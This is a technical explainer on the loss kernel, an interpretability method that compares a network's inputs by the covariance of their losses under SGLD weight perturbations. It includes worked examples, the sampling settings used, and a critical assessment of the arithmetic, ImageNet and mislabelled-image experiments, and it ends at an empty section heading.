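# The loss kernel: comparing inputs by how their losses vary together

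## What the loss kernel measures

The loss kernel is an interpretability method for finding which inputs a trained neural network processes with the same parts of its learned computation. It measures which inputs' errors rise and fall together when the network's weights are disturbed without spoiling its overall performance. Maxwell Adam, Zach Furman and Jesse Hoogland, of the research organisation Timaeus and the University of Melbourne, published it on 30 September 2025.

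A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as w. The per-sample loss ℓ(z; w) measures how wrong the network with weights w is on one example z, such as a photograph with its correct label. Very often it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. The training loss L(w) is the sum of the per-sample losses over the n training examples. Training adjusts w to reduce L, and the trained weights w* are the values where it stopped, usually near a minimum of L but seldom exactly at one.

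Many similarity measures in interpretability compare activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes. The loss kernel instead compares inputs by how their losses vary together when the network's weights change. The authors describe the relationship between the two kinds of similarity as an open question.

### Why one setting of the weights misleads

Structure is hard to find in w* itself because individual weights mean very little. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If you multiply everything going into the unit by 10 and divide every weight going out of it by 10, the network still computes the same function. So a weight of 0.3 has no meaning by itself, because an equally good network has a 3 in the same place.

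Rescaling is the simplest case. In a small classical model, the best setting is an isolated point, and moving away from it in any direction makes the fit worse. But according to *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026), when a network has far more weights than the data can determine, the settings that fit equally well form continuous families, so the loss is constant along some directions and changes only at high order along others.

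Singular learning theory (SLT) is the branch of statistics that studies models of this kind. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over about twenty years, as Daniel Murfet recounts in the AXRP podcast episode *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). A model is regular at w if every small change in the weights changes its predictions to first order, and singular at w otherwise. (Formally, it is regular at w if the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to the weights, is positive definite there.) Mixture models, matrix factorization and neural networks are all singular, as Plummer notes in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026).

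A single point carries so little information in a singular model that SLT studies the whole set of weights with low loss, including how fast that set shrinks as the loss threshold ε is lowered. If there is one weight x and the loss is x², the weights with loss below ε fill an interval of length 2√ε. If the loss is x⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, the intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2, so the flatter loss has an interval ten times as long. The exponent, ½ for x² and ¼ for x⁴, is the learning coefficient λ. In general, the volume of low-loss weights around a solution behaves like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors. The learning coefficient matters for Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over weights (the posterior) instead of a single setting. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains that the posterior favours the solution with the lower λ when two solutions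 have equal loss, by a margin that grows with log n, where n is the number of training examples.

But λ is one number for an entire solution. It measures how much room there is around w* and leaves out how the loss on each input changes as the weights move within that room. The loss kernel is meant to record these changes.

### The probe distribution

The construction starts from the low-loss set, the weights whose training loss is within some ε of the minimum. One could in principle draw weights uniformly from this set and record each sample's loss, but this requires choosing ε, and sampling uniformly from a thin, curved region in millions of dimensions is impractical.

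Adam, Furman and Hoogland therefore replace the sharp edge with a gradual one, giving each w a density proportional to exp(-βL(w)). The larger the inverse temperature β > 0, the more the density concentrates on the lowest losses. They draw approximate samples from this density with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which needs little more than the gradient of L, which training software already computes.

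An exact identity connects the two versions. Let f be any quantity that depends on the weights, measure L from its minimum, and let g(ε) be the integral of f over all weights with loss below ε. Then the average of f under the soft version is

E_β[f] = (β / Z(β)) ∫₀^∞ e^(-βε) g(ε) dε,

where Z(β) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. To prove it, sort the weights by their loss, so that the average becomes an integral of e^(-βε) against g′(ε), and integrate by parts. The boundary term vanishes because, for an analytic loss that is not constant, the exact minimisers have zero volume. The integral is the Laplace transform of g, which is invertible. Hence the soft averages at all temperatures contain the same information as the low-loss integrals at all thresholds.

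This justification is weaker than it may look, because it concerns all temperatures together, and in practice people compute the kernel at only one. An average at a single β combines low-loss sets at every loss threshold, and their separate contributions can't be recovered from it. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, compare the covariances from the sharp cut-off as ε shrinks with those from the soft version as the temperature falls, and call them "closely related but not identical even in the limit".

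The last ingredient is a pull towards w*. Without it the soft version ranges over the entire space of weights, including solutions that have nothing to do with the network under study. With ReLU units there is a further problem: rescaling produces valleys of equal loss that run off to infinity, and the total mass of exp(-βL) can be infinite too. Multiplying by a Gaussian centred on w* cures both, and gives the probe distribution, also called the local posterior:

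p(w) ∝ exp(-βL(w) - (γ/2)‖w - w*‖²).

The localization strength γ sets how tightly the samples stay around the trained weights w*. If the formula uses the mean training loss instead of the sum, the factor in front becomes nβ, and practitioners tune this product. Formally, p is a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the Gaussian. The Gaussian does not represent anyone's prior beliefs, because it is centered on w*, which was learned from the same data that the posterior conditions on. It is better to treat p as a measuring tool whose results depend on β and γ.

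### The kernel and its rescaled form

Draw w from the probe distribution and note the loss on an input z and on another input z′. Both numbers vary from draw to draw, and the loss kernel is their covariance:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)] = E[ℓ(z; w) ℓ(z′; w)] - E[ℓ(z; w)] E[ℓ(z′; w)].

A positive entry means that perturbations that raise the loss on one input tend to raise it on the other. The authors call two inputs functionally coupled when they are sensitive to the same weight perturbations. The training data enter through L, which shapes the probe distribution, but the kernel can compare any labeled inputs, whether or not they are in the training set.

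The diagonal entry K(z, z) is the variance of the loss on z. It is large when that loss swings widely under perturbations that leave the training loss as a whole nearly alone, in other words when the network's performance on z depends on rather precise weight values. An input with a large variance also tends to have large covariances with everything it is coupled to, which makes raw entries hard to compare. The loss correlation removes the scale:

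R(z, z′) = K(z, z′) / √(K(z, z) K(z′, z′)).

R lies between -1 and 1, and its diagonal is always 1. It is therefore useful for comparing pairs of inputs, but K is needed to measure how fragile a single input is.

### An example with two weights

All of this can be computed by hand in a small case. Let the model have two weights, a and b, and three training inputs with losses

ℓ1 = ½(a - 1)², ℓ2 = ½(a + 1)², ℓ3 = ½b².

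The training loss is L = a² + ½b² + 1, with its minimum at w* = (0, 0). With β = 1 and γ = 2, the exponent of the probe distribution is -(a² + ½b² + 1) - (a² + b²), or -2a² - (3/2)b² up to a constant. So a and b are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, Var(a) = 1/4 and Var(b) = 1/3.

Now expand the first two losses as ½a² - a + ½ and ½a² + a + ½. For a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance s, the variance of a² is 2s² and the covariance of a with a² is zero. Therefore

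K(1,1) = s²/2 + s = 1/32 + 1/4 = 0.281,

K(1,2) = s²/2 - s = 1/32 - 1/4 = -0.219,

and R(1,2) = -0.219/0.281 = -0.78. Input 3 depends only on b, which is independent of a, so K(1,3) = 0. The full kernel is:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.281 | -0.219 | 0 |
| Input 2 | -0.219 | 0.281 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |

Inputs 1 and 2 depend on the same weight, but the first loss is lowest at a = 1 and the second at a = -1, and training has settled halfway between. Their entry is strongly negative, and it is the only sign of shared dependence in the table. Ranking neighbours by R from high to low would place input 3, which shares nothing with input 1, closer to input 1 than input 2 is. A negative entry is as much evidence of coupling as a positive one, but a ranking or map that uses the distance 1 - R hides this.

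Losses that depend on separate weights have zero covariance in this example, but zero covariance does not prove that the weights are separate, because covariance measures only linear dependence. Suppose we add a held-out input, which takes no part in training, with loss ½(a + 1/8)². Its covariance with input 1 is s²/2 - s/8 = 1/32 - 1/32 = 0, although both losses are functions of a alone.

The example also shows what γ does. R(1,2) would be -0.60 with no pull and -0.999 with γ = 1,000. When the samples stay very close to w*, only the slopes of the two losses matter, and these are exactly opposite. When the samples spread farther out, the curvature also matters, and the two losses share it.

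### The trace and the singular fluctuation

When the per-sample loss is a negative log-likelihood, the trace of the kernel, which is the sum of K(z, z) over the training set, is called the empirical variance V in SLT. As n grows, the expected value of V tends to 2ν/β, where ν is the singular fluctuation. For a Bayesian model that predicts by averaging over the posterior, the expected gap between the error on new data and the error on the training data shrinks like 2ν/n. According to Shirodkar's summary of the theory, λ and ν together determine the asymptotic generalization error.

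For a regular model with d weights that can represent the true distribution, ν equals d/2, so at β = 1 the trace tends to d, the number of weights. This does not hold for singular models. The kernel's diagonal entries split the trace into contributions from single examples, and its off-diagonal entries extend the same calculation to pairs, including pairs outside the training set.

By definition, the trace equals V exactly. A computed trace can differ from ν, however, because the Gaussian pull reduces the variances that make up the trace. In the two-weight example the trace is 0.62, and without the pull it would be 1.75. When Adam, Furman and Hoogland applied the method to a network trained on the image collection ImageNet, they used nβ = 20 and γ = 4,000. With these settings, the pull outweighs the training loss in every direction where the mean loss has a curvature below 200.

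There is also a dispute about whether SLT's large-data limit tells us much about networks of realistic size. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, an undated LessWrong post, examines a clean singular model whose SLT limit is understood and finds that the limit sets in only with an astronomically large amount of data, roughly exponential in the size of the model. With less data, the post argues, singularities cannot be the only thing that controls degeneracy. If that is right, there is reason for caution in describing the loss kernel as a probe of singular geometry. The covariances would still be well defined, since their definition doesn't involve a limit.

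### The population loss kernel

The kernel described so far depends on the particular n examples in the training set. The geometric results of SLT mostly concern the population loss, which is the expected loss over the whole data distribution. The 2025 paper defines no kernel for that case. Its authors thought it conceivable that one exists and that their kernel estimates it. They hoped that such a kernel would, like λ, stay the same when one rewrites the model in different coordinates.

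Their own kernel lacks this property, because the distance used in the Gaussian pull depends on how the weights are scaled. In the two-weight example, if we replace the weight a with a′, where a = 10a′, the model can still compute the same functions. But the pull now acts on a′, so Var(a) rises from 0.25 to 0.495 and R(1,2) changes from -0.78 to -0.60. Rescaling the weights of real ReLU networks can have the same effect, so two networks that compute the same function can have different loss kernels.

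A population loss kernel did appear in print in May 2026, in a primer by Chris Elliott and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, define the kernel for an arbitrary distribution Π over weights, as the covariance under Π of ℓ(z; w) - ℓ(z; w*) and ℓ(z′; w) - ℓ(z′; w*). Subtracting the loss at w* subtracts a constant, so the covariances are the same as before. If Π comes from the population loss one gets the population kernel, and if it comes from the training loss, the empirical one. The primer needs the pair as a stepping stone to susceptibilities, which measure how an average over weights responds to a small change in the data distribution. It proves nothing about the two kernels itself and credits their convergence to a companion paper, *Linear Response Estimators*. (Anyone following up the references should know that the primer's bibliography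 lists the title of the 2025 loss kernel paper under Furman, Wang and Murfet, as a work in preparation.)

In that companion paper, Elliott and Murfet do prove a convergence theorem for a more general object, the coupling kernel. Under technical conditions on the losses, the difference between the empirical and population kernels tends to zero in probability, for almost every pair of inputs, as nβ → ∞ and β → 0. They cite the 2025 loss kernel as the starting point for the coupling kernel, and they adapt part of the proof from an update to the 2025 paper's appendix that Furman had shared with them before publication.

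On its own, this result is weak. The paper's lemmas show that both kernels shrink towards zero in that limit, at a rate of about 1/(nβ), so their difference vanishes whatever their ratio does. Because the loss correlation R is a ratio, a more useful theorem would show that the kernels agree after multiplication by nβ. Such a theorem seems provable, since the lemmas show that the leading coefficients of the relevant averages agree as β → 0, but Elliott and Murfet do not state one. They also assume exact samples and do not account for the error that SGLD introduces. The population kernel still depends on a prior over weights, so if that prior is a Gaussian of fixed width around w*, the kernel again depends on units.

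## How to compute a loss kernel

To compute a loss kernel you need the trained weights w*, the training data and a set of labeled inputs to compare. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, proceed as follows:

1. Start several independent SGLD runs (chains) at w*.
2. Move each chain by SGLD steps, each of which uses a small random batch of training examples.
3. Discard the first steps of each chain, the burn-in, because they still reflect the starting point.
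4. At every later step, treat the current weights as a draw, run the network forward on all the inputs of interest, and store the losses.
5. Compute K and R from the stored losses.
6. For a map, turn R into the distance 1 - R and pass it to UMAP, a method that places high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together.

### The SGLD step and the estimators

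One step takes the weights from w_t to

w_{t+1} = w_t - (η/2) [ (nβ/m) Σ_{z∈B} ∇ℓ(z; w_t) + γ(w_t - w*) ] + √η ξ_t.

B is a random batch of m training examples. The sum over B, divided by m, estimates the gradient of the mean training loss, and nβ sets how strongly that gradient moves the weights towards lower loss. The term γ(w_t - w*) pulls the weights back towards w*, and ξ_t adds independent Gaussian noise to each weight. The gradient and pull terms scale with the step size η, while the noise scales with its square root. With this scaling, the chain's long-run distribution is close to the probe distribution if η is small and the loss is well behaved.

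The 2025 paper prints this update with n/m in front of the sum and omits β, although its table of settings lists nβ. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same covariances to trace a network's behaviour to its training examples, includes β. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and the ImageNet run used nβ = 20, so code that followed the 2025 paper's printed update would make the gradient term 64,000 times too strong.

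With N draws w_1, …, w_N from all chains together, and μ(z) the average of the N losses on z, the estimate of K is

K̂(z, z′) = (1/(N - 1)) Σ_s (ℓ(z; w_s) - μ(z)) (ℓ(z′; w_s) - μ(z′)),

and the rescaling that turns K into R turns K̂ into R̂, the estimate of R.

Adam and colleagues call both estimators unbiased. But K̂ is unbiased only if the draws are independent, and successive SGLD steps are not. R̂ is a ratio, so it has a small bias even with independent draws. A bigger problem in practice is that μ(z) is a single average over all chains. If the losses are still drifting upwards when recording starts, or if different chains settle at different levels, the estimator counts these shared movements as covariance between inputs.

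### Settings and cost

Adam and colleagues list these settings for their runs. The ImageNet runs use Inception-v1, an image classifier, and the arithmetic run uses a two-layer transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97.

| Run | Batch m | Chains | Draws per chain | Burn-in | Step size η | nβ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet map | 256 | 15 | 500 | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 4,000 |
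| Arithmetic | 512 | 30 | 800 | 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 500 | 30,000 |
| ImageNet with 1,000 wrong labels | 256 | 8 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 4,000 |
| ImageNet, varying γ | 256 | 5 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 | varied |

(For the arithmetic model, the paper's text gives 30,000 draws after burn-in, but 30 chains of 800 draws make 24,000. Counting the burn-in steps as well gives 30,000.)

The ImageNet map covers 10,000 validation images. The run evaluates each image's loss at 7,500 draws (15 chains of 500), which takes 75 million forward passes. The SGLD steps process only about 2.3 million training images, so nearly all the computation goes into evaluating losses. The reported run time is three hours on four A100 GPUs. Once the losses are stored, you can compare any of the 10,000 images without sampling again, but adding new images requires either saved copies of the sampled weights or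 a new run.

The ImageNet map needs only modest storage, with 75 million entries in the table of losses and 100 million in the kernel. Kreer and colleagues point out that one can also update the covariances as the draws arrive, without storing the losses, which saves memory when there are more draws than inputs, as in the arithmetic run.

A covariance matrix estimated from N draws has rank at most N - 1. The ImageNet kernel is a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of rank at most 7,499, so at least 2,501 of its eigenvalues are zero regardless of the true kernel. This doesn't harm a search for nearest neighbours, but it means the matrix can't be inverted and its smallest eigenvalues can't be meaningfully interpreted.

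Successive draws are also correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent draws. In a direction where the loss is flat, each step moves the weights, on average, a fraction ηγ/2 of the way back to w*. That fraction is 10% in the ImageNet map, so a chain's position has little effect on where it is a few dozen steps later. If each draw is one step after the last and the losses respond roughly linearly to the weights, 7,500 draws estimate a covariance about as well as 790 independent ones. Two unrelated images would then show a correlation of about ±0.04 by chance.

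In the arithmetic run, the fraction is 0.3%, and the same calculation gives about 70 independent draws and chance correlations of about ±0.12. After the 200-step burn-in, the variance in flat directions had reached only 70% of its final value, so the chains were still spreading out when recording began. This drift can't have dominated the result, because the covariances between addition and division inputs were still close to zero. A longer burn-in would be a sensible precaution, though, and would take little extra compute.

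### Choosing γ

There is no accepted rule for setting γ. Kreer and colleagues say that there is still no rigorous understanding of how to choose β and γ. Adam and colleagues computed the ImageNet kernel at several values of γ and compared the results in two ways.

To compare whole kernels they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Subtract the row and column means from each of two kernels K₁ and K₂, so that a constant added to every entry makes no difference. Then

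CKA(K₁, K₂) = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ = √⟨K, K⟩. For covariance kernels CKA lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when the centred kernels are the same up to scale. The kernels agreed closely from about γ = 900 to 1,500. Higher γ also made the estimate converge in fewer steps.

Lift measures what an input's nearest neighbours have in common with it. It is the proportion of those neighbours that share a given attribute with the input, divided by the proportion expected by chance. If 5% of random pairs of images have the same dominant colour, and 15% of nearest-neighbour pairs do, the lift for colour is 3. Images were sorted into colour groups by their average red, green and blue values. At low γ, neighbours matched in colour far more often than expected by chance. As γ rose, the lift for colour fell and the lift for category,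 taken from the WordNet hierarchy of nouns, rose sharply.

Part of that rise may come from better estimation. All the runs in the sweep had 6,000 draws, but at lower γ the pull is weaker, so the draws stay correlated for longer. By the calculation above, they are equivalent to about 30 independent draws at γ = 100 and about 400 at γ = 1,300. Noise makes the choice of neighbours more random and lowers every lift, so it could hide category structure at low γ. It can't produce the high lift for colour, which must reflect how the network responds to larger perturbations.

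The agreement at high γ needs a similar caution. As in the two-weight example, only the slopes of the losses matter when the pull is strong enough, and the kernel becomes

K(z, z′) ≈ ∇ℓ(z; w*) · ∇ℓ(z′; w*) / γ.

R is then the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at w*. Computing it needs no sampling, but it carries no information about the shape of the low-loss set, which the kernel was built to capture. Kernels at different high values of γ may therefore agree because they are all approaching this limit. Comparing them with the gradient cosines would test this and take one backward pass per image, but the sweep does not include that comparison. The main ImageNet map uses γ = 4,000, well above the range in which the paper reports agreement, and the paper does not explain the choice.

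Choosing the γ at which neighbours best match known categories is reasonable if the aim is a useful map. Citing that match as evidence that the network organises images by category would be circular, since a different γ would have given a map organised by colour. Holding out some of the images doesn't help much, because they have the same hierarchy and the chosen γ will suit them too.

Although tuning γ this way is circular, it cannot create category structure in a kernel that has none at any setting. It does undermine the claim that category matters more to the network than colour. To support such a claim, one could fix γ beforehand by a criterion that uses no categories, such as convergence of the estimate, or tune it on animals and test it on vehicles and instruments. The simplest safeguard is to publish the lift at every γ tried, as Adam and colleagues do for their sweep.

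### Inputs with the same label

Adam and colleagues noticed that the losses on inputs with the same label are often highly correlated for an uninteresting reason. A classifier's last layer has a separate set of weights for each label. When SGLD adds noise to the weights for "goldfish", the score for "goldfish" shifts on every image, and the losses on all goldfish images rise or fall together.

The effect is easiest to see in an untrained network, where the last layer receives nearly the same input for every image. Noise then shifts each label's score by nearly the same amount on all images. As a result, the losses of two images with the same label have a correlation close to 1. With 1,000 labels, the correlation for two images with different labels is close to zero. In an experiment, ten SGLD steps on an untrained model were enough to recover the labels perfectly. Tight clusters of same-label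 inputs in a kernel are therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything.

To remedy this, they delete the links between same-label inputs when UMAP looks for neighbours, and leave such pairs out when computing lift. This cleans up the map, but the entries of K and R still contain the artefact, so anyone who uses them directly has to correct for it. Holding the last layer fixed during sampling would remove this source of noise, but also any real coupling through that layer. Kreer and colleagues already restrict sampling to chosen weights in their language-model experiments, perturbing the attention weights either alone or together with the MLP layers.

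### Negative correlations on the map

As the two-weight example showed, the distance 1 - R places inputs that depend on the same weights in opposite ways further apart than unrelated inputs. You can't see this on the map, but you can check for it by listing the most negative entries of R for a few inputs. If many are large in magnitude, using 1 - |R| as the distance gives a map of shared dependence regardless of sign.

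A map built from nearest neighbours misses negative covariances, though this problem may be minor for image classifiers at some settings. For Inception-v1, Kreer and colleagues found that the strongest negative covariances were typically about ten times smaller in magnitude than the strongest positive ones. But in the γ sweep, colour structure at γ = 100 was especially clear among the least correlated images, where blue images were paired with orange ones, and the map would miss that pattern.

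### Whether SGLD samples the intended distribution

Everything so far assumes that the chains sample from the probe distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain why theory does not guarantee this. The standard convergence proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly in the weights. A deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, breaks this condition. With N layers and a squared-error loss, its loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly.

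Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore compared five samplers empirically on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. The learning coefficient λ of these networks can be computed exactly. It can also be estimated from how far the average training loss of the draws lies above the loss at w*, so each sampler's estimate can be checked against the exact value. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs diverged.

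SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning did best. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients are large. It gave accurate estimates of λ over a wider range of step sizes. When the step was too large, it failed visibly, with loss spikes, implausibly high estimates or invalid numbers. In a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning. Kreer and colleagues also found that preconditioning gave better results over a wider range of settings. These tests are encouraging for the loss kernel but do not validate it. λ depends only on the average training loss, and a sampler can get that average right while getting the covariances between inputs wrong.

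Ji, Wang and Sun (November 2026) report a less encouraging result in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They estimated λ for parts of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, on a bracket-matching task, and checked whether SGLD stays in a region around w* where the model's predictions barely change. With γ = 100 and other standard settings, none of 48 chains ended inside that region. At the smaller of two step sizes, the weights had typically moved by about three times their own root-mean-square size.

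Keeping the movement to 5% of that size required a γ of about 700,000. With γ this large, the training loss had almost no effect on the chain, which simply sampled the Gaussian around w*. A loss kernel computed from these samples would be close to the gradient cosines described above. So in this model, no value of γ kept SGLD near the trained network while still letting the training loss affect it.

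Ji and colleagues got around this by drawing perturbations directly from a Gaussian, keeping those inside the region and reweighting them by their loss. They compared the results with a quadratic approximation built from the Fisher information matrix. The average loss typically matched the approximation to within 0.04% for perturbations of 2.5% of the weights' typical size, and to within 0.7% for perturbations of 10%. If the losses on single inputs are as close to quadratic near w*, one could compute the loss kernel there from gradients and curvature, without SGLD. But the study perturbed one component at a time, on one synthetic task, and did not measure covariances between inputs. Inception-v1 is also much smaller than the network they studied, so the ImageNet kernel may not have the same problem.

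Timaeus maintains devinterp, a Python library with an SGLD sampler that Kreer and colleagues used. Timaeus' *Welcome to devinterp’s documentation!* (2024) describes the library as being in early development and calls estimating the learning coefficient "more of an art than a science". The example code on PyPI's *DevInterp* page imports a helper for setting nβ, but it does so to estimate λ, so the helper's default may not suit a loss kernel.

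It helps to plot the training loss along each chain and measure how far the weights have moved relative to their size. The loss should level off before recording starts. In a large sweep with very weak localization, Ji and colleagues found that the average loss was still rising during the recorded draws in 90.5% of cases. In a loss kernel, such a rise would appear as positive correlation between almost all inputs. It also helps to compute separate kernels from two halves of the chains and compare them by CKA, then repeat the run with half the step size and twice as many steps. The probe distribution does not depend on the step size η, so if the new kernel differs from the original by more than the two halves differ from each other, the step size is too large or the chains are too short.

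## How to judge whether the kernel shows real structure

Good sampling makes the estimated covariances accurate, but it does not show that they reflect how the network works. Adam and colleagues looked for evidence that they do in four settings: a network trained on two arithmetic tasks, an ImageNet classifier, a classifier trained with some wrong labels, and a classifier at successive stages of training.

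### Two arithmetic tasks

If a network solves two tasks with separate sets of weights, the loss covariance between an input from one task and an input from the other is zero. Call the two sets w_A and w_B. The training loss is then a sum L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B), and the squared distance from w* also splits into one part for each set. The probe distribution therefore factorizes:

p(w) ∝ exp(-βL_A(w_A) - (γ/2)‖w_A - w_A*‖²) × exp(-βL_B(w_B) - (γ/2)‖w_B - w_B*‖²).

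So w_A and w_B are independent, and a loss that depends only on w_A has zero covariance with a loss that depends only on w_B.

The same proof works if the tasks use perpendicular directions in weight space instead of different weights, because the squared distance still splits into separate terms. Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in disjoint weights, and suggest that the mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates. If the new directions are not perpendicular, a random perturbation that disturbs one mechanism tends to disturb the other too, so the covariance between the tasks' losses need not be zero.

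To test the prediction, they trained the modulo-97 transformer until it got every training example right. They then computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. On the UMAP map, addition and division form two well-separated clusters, and the inputs 0/b, whose answer is always 0, form a small third one. Covariances between inputs from different tasks have a narrow, roughly normal distribution around zero. Covariances within each task are much larger, and their distribution is skewed with heavy tails.

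The theorem predicts this for disjoint mechanisms, but the result does not establish that the mechanisms are disjoint. Adam and colleagues say they do not understand the network well enough to tell. Two losses that depend on the same weights can also have almost no covariance if their slopes are nearly perpendicular, as unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space usually are.

The design also gives each task some weights of its own, because each task has its own vocabulary. The weights that represent the number 5 in an addition play no part in representing the 5 in a division, so noise in those weights changes the losses on additions but not on divisions. This is an inference from the set-up, and the paper does not discuss it. Within a task, about one pair of inputs in twenty has a number in common, counting the answers, and such pairs may account for part of the heavy tails. Pairs from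 different tasks never share a token. A stricter test would use one vocabulary for all tasks, with a symbol for the operation, or hold the token weights fixed during sampling.

The small cluster is harder to explain by vocabulary alone. About 50 of the 5,000 division inputs have the answer 0. Every other answer is about as common, yet the paper reports no separate cluster for any of them. The network may handle the trivial case differently, but the inputs 0/b are also the only group of divisions that share both their first number and their answer.

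Adam and colleagues also report that a single axis separates the tasks with an AUC of 0.931. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen input from one task scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They obtained the axis from the average rise in each input's loss under perturbation, E[ℓ(z; w)] - ℓ(z; w*). This AUC is weaker evidence than the covariances, because it would also be high if perturbations raised the loss more on one task than on the other.

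### ImageNet categories

Inception-v1 has no known division into mechanisms to check the kernel against. Adam and colleagues used the WordNet hierarchy as a partial substitute, expecting images from related categories to have correlated losses.

The map of 10,000 validation images has a region of animals and a region of objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds, crustaceans and insects occupy distinct parts of the animal region, and musical instruments and vehicles form groups in the object region. Individual images often resemble their nearest neighbours in more than category. A fluffy fur coat is near fluffy animals, cluttered rooms are near other cluttered rooms, and electronic devices on white backgrounds are near each other. The appendix adds randomly chosen examples from a set of 2,500 images, which partly guards against cherry-picking.

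To measure the pattern, they took each image's 30 nearest neighbours with a different label and computed the lift for sharing a WordNet ancestor at a given depth in the hierarchy. The lift was above 1 and was highest for ancestors at intermediate depths. It was also higher for images whose labels were deeper in the hierarchy.

The increase with label depth may be partly an artefact of the formula. The observed rate covers only images whose labels lie at one depth, while the chance rate, as printed, covers all pairs. Suppose one category holds 10% of the images and 90 others hold 1% each. A random pair shares a category with probability 0.1² + 90 × 0.01² = 0.019. An image from the large category matches 10% of randomly chosen neighbours, so its lift is 0.1 / 0.019 ≈ 5.3 even if the kernel contains no information. Dog breeds could have this effect in ImageNet, since they make up more than 100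 of its 1,000 labels and lie deep in the hierarchy. Dividing the observed rate by the rate at which random neighbours match images of the same label depth would correct for this.

Leaving out same-label pairs also does not remove every effect of the last layer. Let h(x) be the activations entering that layer for image x. Let r(x) be the network's errors, meaning its probability for each label, minus 1 for the correct label. When the Gaussian pull dominates, noise in the last layer contributes approximately

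(1/γ) (h(x) · h(x′)) (r(x) · r(x′))

to the covariance of the losses on x and x′. Suppose the network gives two images a probability of 0.6 for their correct labels and puts the remaining 0.4 on one wrong label. There are three cases to compare:

| Correct labels | Wrong label | r(x) · r(x′) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same for both images | 0.32 |
| Different | Same for both images | 0.16 |
| Different | Each image's wrong label is the other's correct label | -0.32 |

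The exclusion removes only the pairs in the top row. A husky and a malamute still get a positive contribution if the network partly mistakes both for Eskimo dogs, but a negative one if it mistakes them for each other. Whether the last layer raises or lowers the WordNet lift overall therefore depends on which confusions are common. Recomputing the lift with the last layer held fixed would show which it does. Computing the lift from r(x) · r(x′) alone would also help, since one can get these errors from the network's outputs without perturbing any weights.

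The category structure also depends on γ, as the sweep described earlier showed, so a high lift at one setting is not evidence that the network organizes images mainly by category.

### Images with wrong labels

A network can learn a wrong label only by memorizing it, because the features it uses for other images predict a different label. Adam and colleagues expected such images to have unusually large loss variances K(z, z). They gave 1,000 random training images wrong labels and trained Inception-v1 to convergence. The mean loss variance was 2.138 for the mislabelled images and 1.112 for normal ones. Ranking images by variance separated the two groups with an AUC of 95.8%, and the mislabelled images formed their own cluster on the map.

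They explain the result by saying that memorization requires very precise weights. An expansion by Kreer and colleagues makes this more concrete. Let g and H_z be the slope and curvature of the loss on z at w*, and let A be the covariance matrix of the sampled weights. In a regular model, the leading terms are

K(z, z) ≈ gᵀAg + ½ tr(H_z A H_z A).

A is small in directions where the training loss curves sharply. Damaging a feature that the model uses for thousands of dog photographs raises the training loss a lot, so perturbations that do this are unlikely under the probe distribution. Damaging the model's memory of one mislabelled photograph barely changes the training loss, so the probe distribution includes such perturbations, and the loss on that photograph varies widely.

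Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide independent support for this picture in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized. The loss on each memorized example curves sharply along some directions, but these differ between examples, so the average loss is flatter along them than along directions that many examples use. In the last layer, the most sharply curved 10% of directions responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorized ones.

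The shape of the training loss may have had little effect on the mislabelling result, though. That run used the same γ and nβ as the ImageNet map, so the pull outweighs the training loss except in sharply curved directions, and in other directions A is close to the identity matrix divided by γ. The variance then depends mainly on how steep and curved each image's own loss is, which one can estimate without SGLD.

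An AUC of 95.8% is also less useful in practice than it sounds, because fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.28 million training images is mislabelled. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the mislabelled images also flags about 0.7% of the normal ones, giving 500 correct detections and roughly 9,000 false alarms. Some of the false alarms may still be worth examining. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023), which measured how sharply the loss curves around each data point, found rare and ambiguous images as well as mislabelled ones among the highest scores.

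It is also unclear whether the normal images came from the training set. Adam and colleagues write that their Inception-v1 experiments evaluate validation images, but the mislabelled images were training images. If the normal images were not, the comparison mixes the effect of a wrong label with the effect of the model having been trained on the image.

### The map during training

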